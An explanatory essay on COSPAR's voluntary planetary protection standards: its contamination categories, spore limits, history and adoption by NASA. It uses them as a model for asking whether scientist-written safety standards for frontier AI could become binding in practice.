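# Can scientific bodies set safety standards for frontier AI that are binding in practice?

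## What is COSPAR, and when is a voluntary standard binding in practice?

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) is a nongovernmental international scientific body that promotes space research. Since the 1960s it has maintained guidelines on planetary protection, the practice of preventing spacecraft from carrying Earth life to other worlds or possible alien life to Earth. COSPAR has no power to enforce these guidelines, but national space agencies treat them as requirements. Private missions do so less reliably. COSPAR is therefore a useful case for studying whether developers would follow safety standards written by scientists for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

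### The committee and its panel

The International Council of Scientific Unions, now the International Science Council, set up COSPAR in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. By its own account, COSPAR served as a bridge between East and West in its early years because it ignored politics and considered questions only from a scientific point of view.

COSPAR's members are national scientific institutions and international scientific unions, according to its *Members* page. An undated page, COSPAR ISWAT's *Committee on Space Research (COSPAR)*, lists 46 national institutions and 13 unions. Belgium's member is its Royal Academy. BELSPO, the Belgian government's science policy office, notes that governments have no direct representation. Representatives of the members sit on the Council, which COSPAR's *Council* identifies as the highest body. The Council meets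 every two years, and a smaller Bureau runs COSPAR in between. COSPAR (2025) also claims a network of more than 13,000 space scientists, with aerospace companies as partners.

Governments have seats on the Panel on Planetary Protection, the COSPAR body that matters most here. COSPAR fills the panel with roughly equal numbers of independent scientists and space agency nominees. The panel currently has twelve agency members, including appointees of NASA, the European Space Agency and the agencies of China, Russia, India and Japan. The independent scientists serve four years and can renew once, whereas agency members stay for as long as their agencies want. The chair and the two vice-chairs may not represent an agency. Agencies therefore help write the guidelines that apply to them, which probably makes the guidelines easier to follow but the panel less independent.

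The panel reviews peer-reviewed findings and recommends policy changes, which the Bureau must approve. For the 2026 edition, the panel endorsed the text on 6 October 2025 and the Bureau approved it on 7 November. The panel leaves the engineering to whoever flies the mission, and the national or international authority responsible for treaty compliance certifies that the mission has met the requirements.

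### Why scientists feared contamination

Forward contamination is the contamination of another world by material from Earth, and backward contamination is the reverse. *Space Research Ethics* explains that researchers on Earth seldom need to worry about microbes on their instruments, because microbes are already everywhere. Mars may have none. If a lander brought bacteria there and a later instrument detected bacteria, scientists would struggle to tell whether they came from Mars or Earth. COSPAR (2026), the current edition of the policy, adds that mistaking Earth bacteria for Martian life could keep a returned sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict guidelines for every later mission.

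COSPAR considers the chance that Earth microbes would multiply on other worlds extremely low. Most of their surfaces look hostile to all known life, though some pockets might support growth. Scientists still worry about contamination because they may get only one chance to study an untouched world.

The concern with backward contamination is the safety of the Earth's own biosphere, which the policy ranks first among the priorities for Mars. Under NASA's definition, reproduced in *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration*, missions are to "understand and control" forward contamination but "rigorously prevent" backward contamination.

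The policy covers little beyond these two concerns. It does not protect the Moon or the planets for their own sake, and it does not cover space debris or heritage sites. *Space Research Ethics* warns against treating COSPAR as a general ethical authority, because its judgements depend mainly on the value of research into life beyond Earth. This narrow scope may well have helped, because biologists and engineers can agree on how many spores a lander may carry without first agreeing on what ethical duties people have to Mars.

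### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The legal background is the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), lists 116 parties at the start of 2025.

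Article IX obliges those states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", and to avoid harm to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. They must adopt "appropriate measures" to do so "where necessary". The treaty does not define these terms or specify how clean a spacecraft must be. It also names nobody to decide when a measure is necessary, which in practice leaves that decision to each state. A state that expects its own mission to interfere harmfully with the activities of others must consult them beforehand, and a state worried about another's mission may request consultation, but the procedure goes no further. Article VII makes launching states liable for damage to other states and their citizens, but under Article II no state can own any part of Mars, so it is hard to see who could claim a loss if a Martian valley were contaminated.

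COSPAR's panel supplies the detail that the treaty lacks, and so decides in practice what "harmful contamination" means. *Toward “Safe” Chemicals and Materials on Mars* notes that the guidelines restrict only microbial contamination, although human missions would release many other chemicals and materials. The treaty's phrase doesn't require that reading, which follows from what the scientists on the panel were trying to protect.

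A company is not a party to the treaty, so Article IX puts no duty on it directly. Article VI, however, makes governments internationally responsible for national activities in space, private as well as public, and requires them to authorise and continuously supervise the private ones. A state that authorises a private Mars lander therefore needs some way to judge whether the lander will contaminate Mars harmfully, and COSPAR's policy already provides one. But the treaty does not mention COSPAR, so a government could use a different standard, or a very lenient one, and still claim that it had done its duty.

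### Soft law, and three tests of its hold

Lawyers call texts like COSPAR's policy soft law, meaning rules that carry no legal obligation but still shape conduct. Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, notes that the term has no accepted definition but usually covers any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that sets out principles, standards or other expected behaviour. She uses the term for convenience, though she considers the word "law" a misnomer. Some scholars, she reports, distinguish hard law from soft law by whether a breach has legal or political consequences. She adds that these consequences can be hard to tell apart, since a government may recall its ambassador in response to either kind of breach.

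Soft law can also become binding when states copy it into a treaty, turn it into custom by consistent practice, or use it as a model for domestic legislation. Space law began this way. The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration of principles for outer space in 1963, and the 1967 treaty recalls it in its preamble. Shelton points out that the declaration gave many states a say when only two powers were active in space.

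Of the functions on Shelton's list, filling gaps in an existing treaty best describes COSPAR's policy. The policy is unusual, though, because most of her examples come from states or from organisations that states created, and COSPAR is neither. The nearest thing to an endorsement by governments came in 2017, when the UN committee on outer space noted COSPAR's long-standing role in maintaining the policy as a "reference standard" for spacefaring nations. Coustenis, Hedman and Doran (2022), the panel's three officers, understandably cite that passage prominently in *Planetary Protection*. But "noting" something is mild in UN language, and it put no state under a duty.

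Legal form therefore tells us little about how closely such a text is followed. Shelton writes of "sincere and deeply held expectations of compliance" with norms that no court will enforce. A legally voluntary standard is binding in practice when those it addresses generally follow it because they would lose something by departing from it. Three tests determine whether a standard meets this definition.

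**Do those it applies to follow it when nobody can compel them?** Space agencies are a better test of this than their engineers, because no outside body can order an agency to adopt COSPAR's contamination categories, the five classes into which the policy sorts missions. An engineer who follows an agency's contamination rules is following orders, which is little evidence of COSPAR's own influence. The best evidence comes from missions for which compliance was expensive or awkward. An agency can comply with hardly any effort when it sends a probe to a lifeless asteroid, so a tally that included many such probes would make the standard look more binding than it is.

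**Do agencies lose anything by departing from the standard?** If not, those that comply may only be doing what they would have done anyway. The loss can be a refused licence, a lost partner on a joint mission or a damaged reputation among scientists. An agency that sends a contaminated lander to look for life on Mars also spoils its own experiment, even if nobody penalises it. A company that goes to Mars for some other purpose has no such experiment to protect, so it needs another reason to comply.

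A powerful agency may willingly follow a rule for decades if it can rewrite the rule whenever it likes. On paper, COSPAR's procedure guards against any one agency doing so. NASA holds one of the twelve agency seats, no agency can supply the chair, and the Bureau makes the final decision. These safeguards protect the text but not its application. Because national authorities certify their own missions, an agency that disliked a COSPAR guideline could leave the text alone and hold its missions to a different rule.

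### A ladder of force

The three tests concern conduct, but a standard also has a formal status, which can be weaker or stronger without any change to its wording. The Peace Palace Library, a law library in The Hague, similarly explains soft law as a way to capture the varying degrees of force that rules have. For technical standards, it helps to distinguish five degrees.

| Rung | What it is | What a party risks by ignoring it |
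|---|---|---|
| Advice | An expert opinion for whoever asks | A bad result |
| Reference standard | A published text that governments or agencies recognise as the normal measure | Criticism, and awkward questions from partners |
| Contract or agency rule | A requirement that an agency puts on its own staff, contractors or partners | Discipline, or loss of the contract or partnership |
| Licence condition | A requirement that a company must meet before a regulator lets it proceed | Refusal or loss of the licence |
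| Statute | A requirement that a legislature writes into law | Penalties that courts can enforce |

A standard becomes more binding through a legal hook, a provision of a treaty, law, licence or contract that gives an outside standard legal effect. The scientists who wrote the standard need not do anything for this to happen, and may not even want it. The same text can also be binding for some people and not for others. Shelton gives the example of a judgment by the European Court of Human Rights, which binds the state in the case and is only persuasive for other states. Similarly, a limit on spores could be a contractual duty for a firm that builds a lander for a space agency and only a suggestion for a firm that builds its own.

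Standards with more legal force usually constrain behavior more, but not always. A statute that nobody enforces may change very little, and Shelton finds that nonbinding commitments have sometimes worked as well as law.

By COSPAR's own description, its policy is on the second rung. The preamble calls it an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard", offered "for the reference of spacefaring nations" to guide their compliance with the treaty. Elsewhere the policy uses mandatory language, stating that everyone who conducts space activities beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls" suited to the mission and its target. But it only recommends that missions submit a planetary protection plan before launch, an account of the procedures within six months after launch, and a further report within a year of the mission's end, so a mission that submits nothing breaks no rule. The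 panel also reviews individual missions, but only when a state asks, and its reviews are advisory.

*The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding and describes them as "globally supported". Its writers are officers and members of the panel, several of them from the agencies in question, so the paper gives an insider's view of how well the policy is working. It is better evidence of what the agencies are willing to sign than of what they do when a guideline gets in the way of a mission.

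### The equivalent for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are expensive to train and have many uses, some of them dangerous. A counterpart to COSPAR's policy would need an evaluation standard and a containment standard. The evaluation standard would be an agreed way to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and to judge the result. It would do roughly what COSPAR's categories do for missions. The judgement would often depend on a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The containment standard would be an agreed level of protection against theft, misuse or escape of the model, including security for its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Its closest equivalents in planetary protection are the cleanroom and the sealed sample container. Developers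 already publish policies, called safety frameworks, that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Each developer writes its own framework and can amend it, so a framework alone does not pass the third test.

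## What do COSPAR's contamination categories require?

COSPAR assigns missions to five categories according to where the craft is going and what it will do there. A mission to a world where life might exist or have left traces gets a higher category than a mission to one where nobody expects either. A lander may get a higher category than an orbiter of the same world. The policy is voluntary, so "must" in this section means what a team has to do to comply with the 2026 edition, which is current.

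| Category | Example | Paperwork | Cleaning | Flight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lander on Io | Little or none | None | Keep the rocket's parts off Mars |
| II | Venus orbiter | Short plan and brief reports | None, except a cleanroom for the outer planets | As for I |
| III | Mars orbiter | As for II, plus contamination control and, where needed, an inventory of organic materials | Cleanroom, and removal of microbes where needed | Limit on the chance of a crash |
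| IV | Mars lander | As for III, plus plans for counting and killing microbes | Cleanroom, microbe counts and limits, sterilisation of some parts | Limit on the chance of an accidental crash |
| V | Return of a Mars sample | Outbound category, plus continued monitoring of the project | Sealed sample, sterile or sealed hardware | No crash on Earth or the Moon |

### Categories I and II, and the Moon

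Category I covers bodies of no direct interest to research on the origin of life, such as Mercury, some asteroids and Jupiter's moon Io. A lander bound for Io needs no cleaning. The policy's tables are inconsistent on documentation, with one requiring it for Category I and another listing none. The remaining precaution is trajectory biasing, which means aiming the launch vehicle slightly off target so that its spent stages miss any protected world. The chance that any part of the launch vehicle hits Mars within 50 years of launch must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

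Category II covers missions to bodies that matter to research on life's origins but where Earth organisms have only a remote chance of compromising that research. These bodies include Venus, comets and the giant planets. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) lists the two Voyager probes and New Horizons, which flew past Pluto, in this category. A Category II team writes a short plan naming the places its craft might hit, then brief reports before launch, after launch, after the encounter and at the end of the mission. New Horizons would have to meet more requirements today, because COSPAR now counts Pluto among the icy worlds, and missions to these start in Category III.

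COSPAR has changed the Moon's category as scientists learned more about it. The Apollo samples looked too dry even for the chemistry that precedes life, so COSPAR put the Moon in Category I. Robotic missions in the early 2000s suggested that permanently shadowed craters hold ice, possibly with a layered record of the Solar System's history. Coustenis and colleagues recount that COSPAR moved the Moon to Category II in 2008 and asked every lander for a full inventory of its organic (carbon-containing) materials. In 2021 it relaxed that rule for most of the surface by creating two subcategories.

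A lunar orbiter now needs only the basic paperwork. A lander in Category IIa, which covers most of the surface, must also list the organic gases, propellant residues and exhaust products it releases. The list includes exhaust because gases released anywhere on the Moon can drift to cold, permanently shadowed craters and freeze there. In Category IIb, which covers those craters and the poles (in particular south of 79°S and north of 86°N), the team must list all organic materials above one kilogram.

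Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, a NASA presentation to a committee of the US National Academies, stress that there are no limits on the type or quantity of organic material a lunar lander may carry, and that missions already hold the data they have to report. But they also say that the growing pace and complexity of lunar missions are starting to "call into question the value and intent of reporting". Paperwork that takes a single mission little effort can still become unpopular when there are many missions.

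### Category III: limiting the chance of a crash

Category III applies to craft that fly past or orbit Mars or an icy world. These craft are not meant to land, so the main requirement is a limit on the chance of a crash. For a Mars orbiter, the chance must be at most 1 in 100 during the first 20 years after launch and 5 in 100 during the next 30. A team that cannot meet these limits may instead clean its orbiter to the standard for a Mars lander. COSPAR also recommends that teams assemble Category III and IV craft in a cleanroom.

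JUICE, a European Space Agency mission launched in April 2023, shows how a team does the calculation for an icy world. In July 2032 it will fly twice past Jupiter's moon Europa, which probably has an ocean under a fairly thin shell of ice. The chance that JUICE contaminates that ocean must be below 1 in 10,000. Engineers could calculate this by multiplying the chance of a crash by the chance that microbes survive it and the chance that the survivors reach the water. Witasse, Sarri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* that the team avoided this lengthy analysis by considering only the chance of a crash, in effect treating any crash as contamination.

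The team then added up two risks. The first was that a mishap near a flyby, such as the craft switching into safe mode, would lead to a collision with Europa. The second was that the craft would fail completely and drift into Europa within the next 1,000 years. The total was below 1 in 10,000. The method ignores the effect of cleaning the craft, so it overstates the risk, but it also avoids disputes about how well bacteria survive near Jupiter.

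### Category IV: cleaning a Mars lander

Category IV covers landers and other craft that enter the environment of Mars or an icy world. For Mars, COSPAR limits the bioburden, the number of living microbes on the craft. Technicians cannot count every microbe, so they count bacterial spores, a dormant form that some bacteria take. They heat a sample to 80 °C for 15 minutes, which kills most ordinary cells, then keep it on a nutrient gel at 32 °C for 72 hours and count what grows. NASA's scientists chose spores early in the Viking programme, whose craft landed on Mars in 1976, because spores survive harsh conditions and resist sterilisation. A treatment that kills them should kill most other microbes too.

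A lander with no instruments for finding present-day life falls into Category IVa, and it must meet these limits:

- an average of at most 300 spores per square metre of surface
- at most 300,000 spores on all its surfaces together
- at most 500,000 spores in total, including those inside joints and materials such as paint, glue and foam

Category IVb is for landers that look for present-day life. They must meet the IVa limits and also carry no more than 30 spores, either on the whole lander or on the parts that collect, move and analyse samples. A team that sterilises only those parts must also keep them from picking up new microbes. If an instrument is especially sensitive, its sensitivity determines the spore limit.

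Category IVc is for missions to a special region, a place on Mars where Earth organisms are likely to replicate. A mission falls into IVc even if it carries no instruments for detecting life. If the craft lands in a special region, the limit of 30 spores applies to the whole lander. If a rover drives into one or a drill reaches it, the team may sterilise only the parts that touch it.

Sampling a lander can't detect as few as 30 spores, so the team calculates the figure. It first shows that the craft meets the limit of 300,000 spores, then applies a treatment that kills at least 9,999 of every 10,000, leaving at most 30. The result therefore depends on the count before treatment and on knowing how effective the treatment is.

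Most of the cleaning is simple. Technicians wipe surfaces with an alcohol solution and test them, and they bake parts that tolerate heat, such as parachutes and thermal blankets, at 110 °C or more. For ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover, technicians heated hardware at 125 °C for more than 35 hours, according to Coustenis and colleagues.

### Why the spore limits are hard on large landers

A lander with 1,000 square metres of surface reaches the average limit of 300 spores per square metre and the surface limit of 300,000 spores at the same time. A smaller lander reaches the average limit first, while a larger one reaches the surface limit first, so its permitted average is 300,000 divided by its area in square metres.

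| Surface area (m²) | Spores at 300 per m² | Highest average allowed (per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 1,500 | 450,000 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 900,000 | 100 |

A lander of 1,500 square metres may therefore carry only two-thirds as many spores per square metre as one of 1,000. The limit on the total adds to the difficulty, because if the surfaces use their full allowance, only 200,000 spores remain for joints and the inside of materials, and a larger craft has more of both.

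Benardini and colleagues call the present rules "not sufficient" for robotic missions above 1,500 square metres, for crewed missions and for missions that use Martian resources. They don't explain the 1,500 figure, but the reason may be that the spore allowance stays fixed however large the craft is. Crewed missions are harder still because people constantly shed microbes. COSPAR accepts that a crew cannot do everything inside closed systems, and for crewed Mars missions it offers principles, such as quarantine and continued monitoring, instead of a spore count. NASA wants rules that set a level of risk and let each mission choose its method. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed adding this option for Mars in September 2026.

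### The probabilities behind the limits

The spore limits are a proxy for the probability of contamination. COSPAR's default guideline is that a mission should have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a world during the period of biological exploration, when scientists expect to look for signs of life there. This period lasts 50 years from each mission's launch for Mars and 1,000 years from the start of this century for icy worlds. COSPAR attributes the difference to how often it expects missions to visit. NASA considers the Moon's period to be over, which is why lunar landers need not report microbes.

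The general guideline is to keep the chance of contamination below 1 in 1,000. For a lander carrying the full 500,000 spores to meet it, the average spore must have less than about a 1 in 500 million chance of starting a colony on Mars. No experiment on Earth could measure so small a chance. COSPAR attributes the actual Mars limits to a probability-based approach that developed over decades around a figure of 1 in 10,000 for growth on Mars. A mission team only has to count spores and doesn't have to repeat that reasoning.

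Icy worlds have no such preset count, so teams must work with the probability itself. The limit is 1 in 10,000, which is ten times stricter than the general limit and applies over a period twenty times as long. The US National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) traces this figure to a 2000 report on Europa, whose writers could not agree on how to extend COSPAR's categories to that moon. They instead recommended that each mission have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever putting a single living organism into Europa's ocean.

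The 2012 committee advised against estimating such chances by multiplying a chain of factors. According to *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest*, the committee's reason was that many of the factors are highly uncertain and often not independent. This objection is serious because errors in the factors multiply too. COSPAR kept the probability limit but asks teams to use conservative estimates for poorly known quantities. JUICE's shortcut is an extreme version of that advice.

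### Category V: bringing samples home

Category V covers every mission that returns to Earth or the Moon, and it applies on top of the category for the outbound flight. COSPAR treats Earth and the Moon as one environment so that people can travel freely between them. Samples from the Moon or Venus fall under "unrestricted Earth return", which adds no requirements beyond those for the outbound flight.

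COSPAR restricts the return of samples from Mars. The lander that collects them must normally meet the Category IVb limits, so that scientists don't later mistake Earth bacteria for Martian ones. The returning craft must break the chain of contact, meaning that nothing that has touched Mars may reach Earth unless it is sterile or sealed. After landing, a laboratory must keep the sample contained until it has sterilised it or tested it for life and biological hazards. If the team suspects a leak on the way home and cannot sterilise the sample, it must abandon the sample. COSPAR prohibits a crash on return absolutely, rather than setting an acceptable probability for one.

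For samples from asteroids, comets and icy worlds, the mission team answers six questions, such as whether the evidence suggests that the body never had liquid water, or that equivalent material already reaches Earth in meteorites. The sample is restricted only if all six answers are "no" or "uncertain".

### How COSPAR revises the policy

Before the panel recommends a change to the Bureau, a subcommittee or an outside group reviews the published research, and the panel consults other scientists and the agencies. The policy also gives COSPAR's Council a role in validating changes, though the editorial accompanying the 2026 edition records only the Bureau's approval.

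The panel's agency members take part throughout, and its independent scientists come from COSPAR's commissions on the planets and on life sciences. Industry had only one member on the 2025 panel, who served *ex officio* from COSPAR's Committee on Industry Relations.

In 2021 a subcommittee looked at whether the spore limits for Mars were still justified. Coustenis and colleagues report that it found neither enough new evidence nor enough agreement among scientists to change them. It listed what researchers would need to know before relaxing the limits, including how hazards on the Martian surface combine to kill microbes and how far the wind might carry them.

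The revision for icy worlds did produce a change. The old policy put Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus in Category III. Other icy bodies had no category or were in a provisional class, II*, which required a special analysis before a final assignment. Evidence was growing that some of them, such as Ganymede and Titan, might also have habitable oceans, though at greater depth. *Planetary Protection of Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) set out a subcommittee's ideas for comment after discussion at three panel meetings. The subcommittee had already presented them at COSPAR's 2022 assembly and to the National Academies' committee on planetary protection. A later peer-reviewed proposal, *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), recommended among other things that every sample from an icy world be restricted.

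In response to comments, Doran and other panel members published a second paper in 2026 that replaced the blanket restriction on samples with the six questions. They also refined the definition of an icy world and added Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. ESA had meanwhile commissioned a review from the European Science Foundation. In *Review of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Update for Icy Worlds Exploration*, Tobie, Bouquet and colleagues (2025) backed the proposed temperature threshold and a Category III default, but they found the definition ambiguous and suggested one that would cover Titan and Ceres without special additions. Outside reviewers could evidently influence the panel but not control it, as the panel kept a definition that depends on shape and ice content. The final text needs footnotes to explain that definition and a separate paragraph to justify including Ceres.

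The most important change was to the trigger for concern, which used to be the presence of liquid water and is now a temperature above −28 °C, because no known Earth organism can replicate below that point. Some salty water stays liquid below −40 °C, but it holds so little usable water that nothing from Earth could grow in it, so a rule based on liquid water would have flagged places that pose no risk. Tobie and colleagues note that some microbes may keep up a minimal metabolism in colder conditions, but they agree that replication is the right thing to measure.

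Under the new procedure, the team first estimates the chance that any piece of its craft will reach a place warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years. If that chance is below 1 in 10,000, the mission drops to Category II. Otherwise it stays in Category III or IV, and the team must show that the chance of a *living* microbe reaching such a place is below 1 in 10,000. For this second estimate, the team can factor in how many microbes were aboard at launch and how many would die on the way.

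The new rules don't apply to missions that are already flying or at an advanced stage of development. Doran and colleagues had described this exemption as established precedent in 2023. No agency has to rebuild a nearly finished spacecraft when scientists revise the rules, which probably makes agencies more willing to accept revisions.

### What makes the policy usable

The policy has only about ten categories, including subcategories, and a mission planner can look up the starting category in a one-page table of destinations and mission types. With so few categories, missions with quite different risks can end up with the same requirements.

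It also gives Mars engineers something they can measure. The spore count is an imperfect proxy because the test detects only microbes that survive the heating and grow in air at moderate temperatures. It could easily miss the microbes best suited to a cold ocean without oxygen. For icy worlds, COSPAR therefore asks teams to develop methods for finding the particular organisms that might survive there. NASA is also working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on genetic methods that could supplement or replace the spore test. For now, though, the spore test has the great advantage that engineers can clean hardware that fails and test it again.

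A mission to an icy world starts in Category III or IV by default, and its team must show that it belongs in Category II. JUICE will end its mission by crashing into Ganymede, but its team could make this case because a 2013 study found that material from the crash would need at least 7,000 years to reach a warm enough place in the moon's ice. The team behind Dragonfly, a mission to Titan, made a similar case. COSPAR expects that few missions to Europa and Enceladus could do so, because water may lie close to the surface there. The rest would have to clean their spacecraft.

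## How did the categories become requirements for national space agencies?

Space agencies gradually made COSPAR's categories binding on their own staff by writing them into internal rules. NASA did much to shape the guidelines it later adopted. For example, the spore limits for Mars landers come from a NASA mission of the 1970s.

### From CETEX to the 1964 resolution

In 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions, COSPAR's parent body, set up the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX). The space lawyers Sterns and Tennen (2002) report that CETEX advised against soft landings on the Moon that would release large amounts of gas, pending further study. In 1961, at the Council's request, COSPAR took over the subject and formed a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments.

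NASA adopted contamination policies for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963 on the advice of the National Academies' Space Studies Board, according to the Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017). COSPAR followed a year later.

In February 1964 the Consultative Group urged launching nations to send only flyby missions to Mars for the time being. In May a study group met in Florence to work out numerical limits. The meeting papers in COSPAR's files list eight participants, including a NASA official, a microbiologist from the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who acted as rapporteur. They worried mainly that contamination would spoil the search for life on Mars. They calculated that if a single organism divided every 30 days and none of its descendants died, it would produce about as many bacteria in eight years as live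 on Earth.

The study group called the scientific desirability of sterility "absolute", but chose the degree of sterility "so planetary exploration will not be impossibly difficult". It set an acceptable risk for about a decade of landings, made what it considered conservative assumptions about microbes and spacecraft, and calculated a limit for each mission from these. COSPAR accepted these limits in its Resolution 26, which the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* quotes. For craft meant to land or enter an atmosphere, COSPAR wanted "a sterilization level such that the probability of a single viable organism aboard" would be less than 1 in 10,000. For unsterilised craft that would only fly past or orbit a planet, it limited the chance of an accidental crash to 3 in 100,000.

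The exact wording matters because NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, cited the 1964 figure in a directive of September 2026. The directive, which Cowing (2026) published as *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, describes the figure of 1 in 10,000 as a limit on the chance of exposing a world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. Resolution 26 was much stricter, because it limited the chance that a lander carried even one living organism, whether or not it could grow on Mars. Isaacman also attributes the figure simply to the limits of dry-heat sterilisation at the time. The study group derived its figures from the risk it was willing to accept, though it did check that known methods could achieve them.

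Besides numerical standards, the Consultative Group wanted an international code for sterilising spacecraft. It also proposed that COSPAR ask the United Nations to declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", where biological research would take priority over everything else and only spacecraft certified as sterilised could go. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not create the preserve. In it, governments accepted the general aim of avoiding harmful contamination but left out the scientists' figures.

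In 1967, however, NASA issued its own order that outbound robotic craft "shall not", within established probabilities, carry Earth life to a planet until scientists had determined whether the planet had life of its own.

### Viking and the move to categories

By 1969 COSPAR had begun to limit the probability of contamination itself, and no longer the probability that a lander carried a living organism. It allowed a total risk of 1 in 1,000 for each planet during the period of biological exploration, and shared that risk out among the spacefaring nations. To show that a mission stayed within its share, a team multiplied six quantities:

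Pc = N₀ × R × Ps × Pi × Pr × Pg

Here Pc is the probability of contamination, N₀ is the number of microbes aboard before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that remains afterwards. The other four terms are the probabilities that a microbe survives the journey (Ps), that the craft reaches the surface (Pi), that the microbe gets out of the craft (Pr) and that it grows on the planet (Pg).

Since COSPAR had fixed Pc, the amount of sterilisation a lander needed depended on the estimates of the other quantities. Engineers could estimate most of these reasonably well, but nobody had much basis for estimating Pg, the probability of growth on Mars. Values published between 1964 and 1978 differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Depending on the value it chose, a team could justify almost no sterilisation or more than any spacecraft could withstand.

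NASA launched its two Viking landers during this dispute. COSPAR's present limits for Mars landers, 300,000 and 30 spores, are Viking's levels before and after technicians sterilised each lander with heat.

Viking also returned the first substantial measurements from the surface of Mars, and NASA asked the US National Research Council to use them to re-estimate Pg. The Council's 1978 report put it at 1 in 10 million for the polar caps and at less than 1 in 10 billion for the rest of the surface. However, the Council had reached these values subjectively, and the argument continued.

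NASA then looked for a way to avoid the calculation. In 1982 it proposed to COSPAR that a mission's requirements should depend on its target and type, and in 1984 COSPAR adopted the category system on that basis. NASA applied the policy to its own missions, starting with Galileo to Jupiter in 1989.

In 1992 a National Research Council committee judged the chance of microbes growing on Mars too small to matter, but it still wanted clean landers because microbes left by one mission could spoil a later search for life. It recommended that ordinary landers meet the limits on microbes that Viking met before sterilisation, and that landers looking for life be sterilised at least as thoroughly as Viking. COSPAR turned this advice into Categories IVa and IVb in the 1990s and added IVc in 2002. Any such limit still implies some assumption about how likely microbes are to grow, but mission teams no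 longer had to defend one.

Until recently, the COSPAR panel behind these decisions had a chair and vice-chairs but no other fixed members, and a proposed amendment went forward if nobody at the business meeting objected. COSPAR reorganised the panel in March 2017 so that every agency affected by the policy could take part, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). COPUOS, the UN committee on outer space, endorsed the new arrangement in June 2017 and that year also noted COSPAR's role in maintaining a "reference standard". By then, NASA had applied the categories for nearly three decades and ESA's own policy was ten years old. The UN's recognition therefore cannot explain why either agency began to comply, though it may make stopping more awkward.

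### How NASA turns a guideline into an order

NASA sets out its planetary protection rules in a series of linked documents, from general policy to laboratory practice. NASA (2026) listed them on a slide it showed to COSPAR's panel in January.

| Level | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Policy directive | NPD 8700.1F (2022) | General policy on safety and mission success |
| Procedural requirements | NPR 8715.24 (2021) | Who must do what, and at which stage |
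| Technical standard | NASA-STD-8719.27 (2022) | Technical details for design and operation |
| Handbook | Planetary Protection Handbook (2025) | Guidance on methods |

NASA's earlier top-level directive was more specific. It dealt only with biological contamination and listed Article IX of the treaty among its applicable documents, but its expiry date passed in June 2022. In 2017 NASA also moved the planetary protection office from the science directorate to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, so the people who check a lander's cleanliness no longer report to the people who fund it.

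COSPAR's guidelines become orders mainly when national space agencies adopt them. NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (NPR 8715.24, 2021) states on its title page that compliance is mandatory for NASA employees, and it uses "shall" only for mandatory actions. It bases mission categories on COSPAR's policy, which it describes as "an accepted approach for demonstrating compliance with the Outer Space Treaty". NASA's order thus applies COSPAR's categories without claiming that COSPAR has authority over NASA, and the word "an" leaves room for another approach.

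A project manager cannot simply choose a category. The process has several steps:

1. The manager consults NASA's planetary protection officer early in the design and requests a category from the head of the directorate that runs the mission.
2. The officer must agree to the category. For higher categories, the agreement of NASA's chief of safety is necessary, on the officer's recommendation.
3. The manager writes a requirements document and a plan for meeting it, which need the same kind of agreement.
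4. The officer carries out independent tests on the hardware and its surroundings, and the manager must give access to both.
5. The manager reports on the results before launch, after launch and at the end of the mission.

A manager who wants to depart from the agreed requirements must report it at the project's regular reviews, where senior officials decide whether the mission proceeds. NASA can also grant formal relief from a requirement through the process it uses for its other safety rules. A project that misses a spore limit can therefore ask for an exception, but it cannot ignore the limit.

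NASA's order covers the agency's own staff, and contractors, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, only as far as their contracts specify. It does not bind the public. NASA may supply equipment or deep-space communications to another organisation's mission, provided the recipient makes "reasonable efforts" to follow measures generally consistent with COSPAR's guidelines or with NASA's own practice.

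The technical standard, which gives the details, took effect on 30 August 2022 and covers a mission from the first choice of category to the disposal of the spacecraft (NASA, 2022). It applies to both crewed and robotic missions.

One weakness is that the order refers to COSPAR's policy as amended in August 2020, so later revisions, including those for icy worlds, do not seem to take effect inside NASA automatically. The order does require categories to reflect current scientific consensus, which lets the planetary protection officer take newer editions into account. But NASA still decides when a change at COSPAR changes its own requirements.

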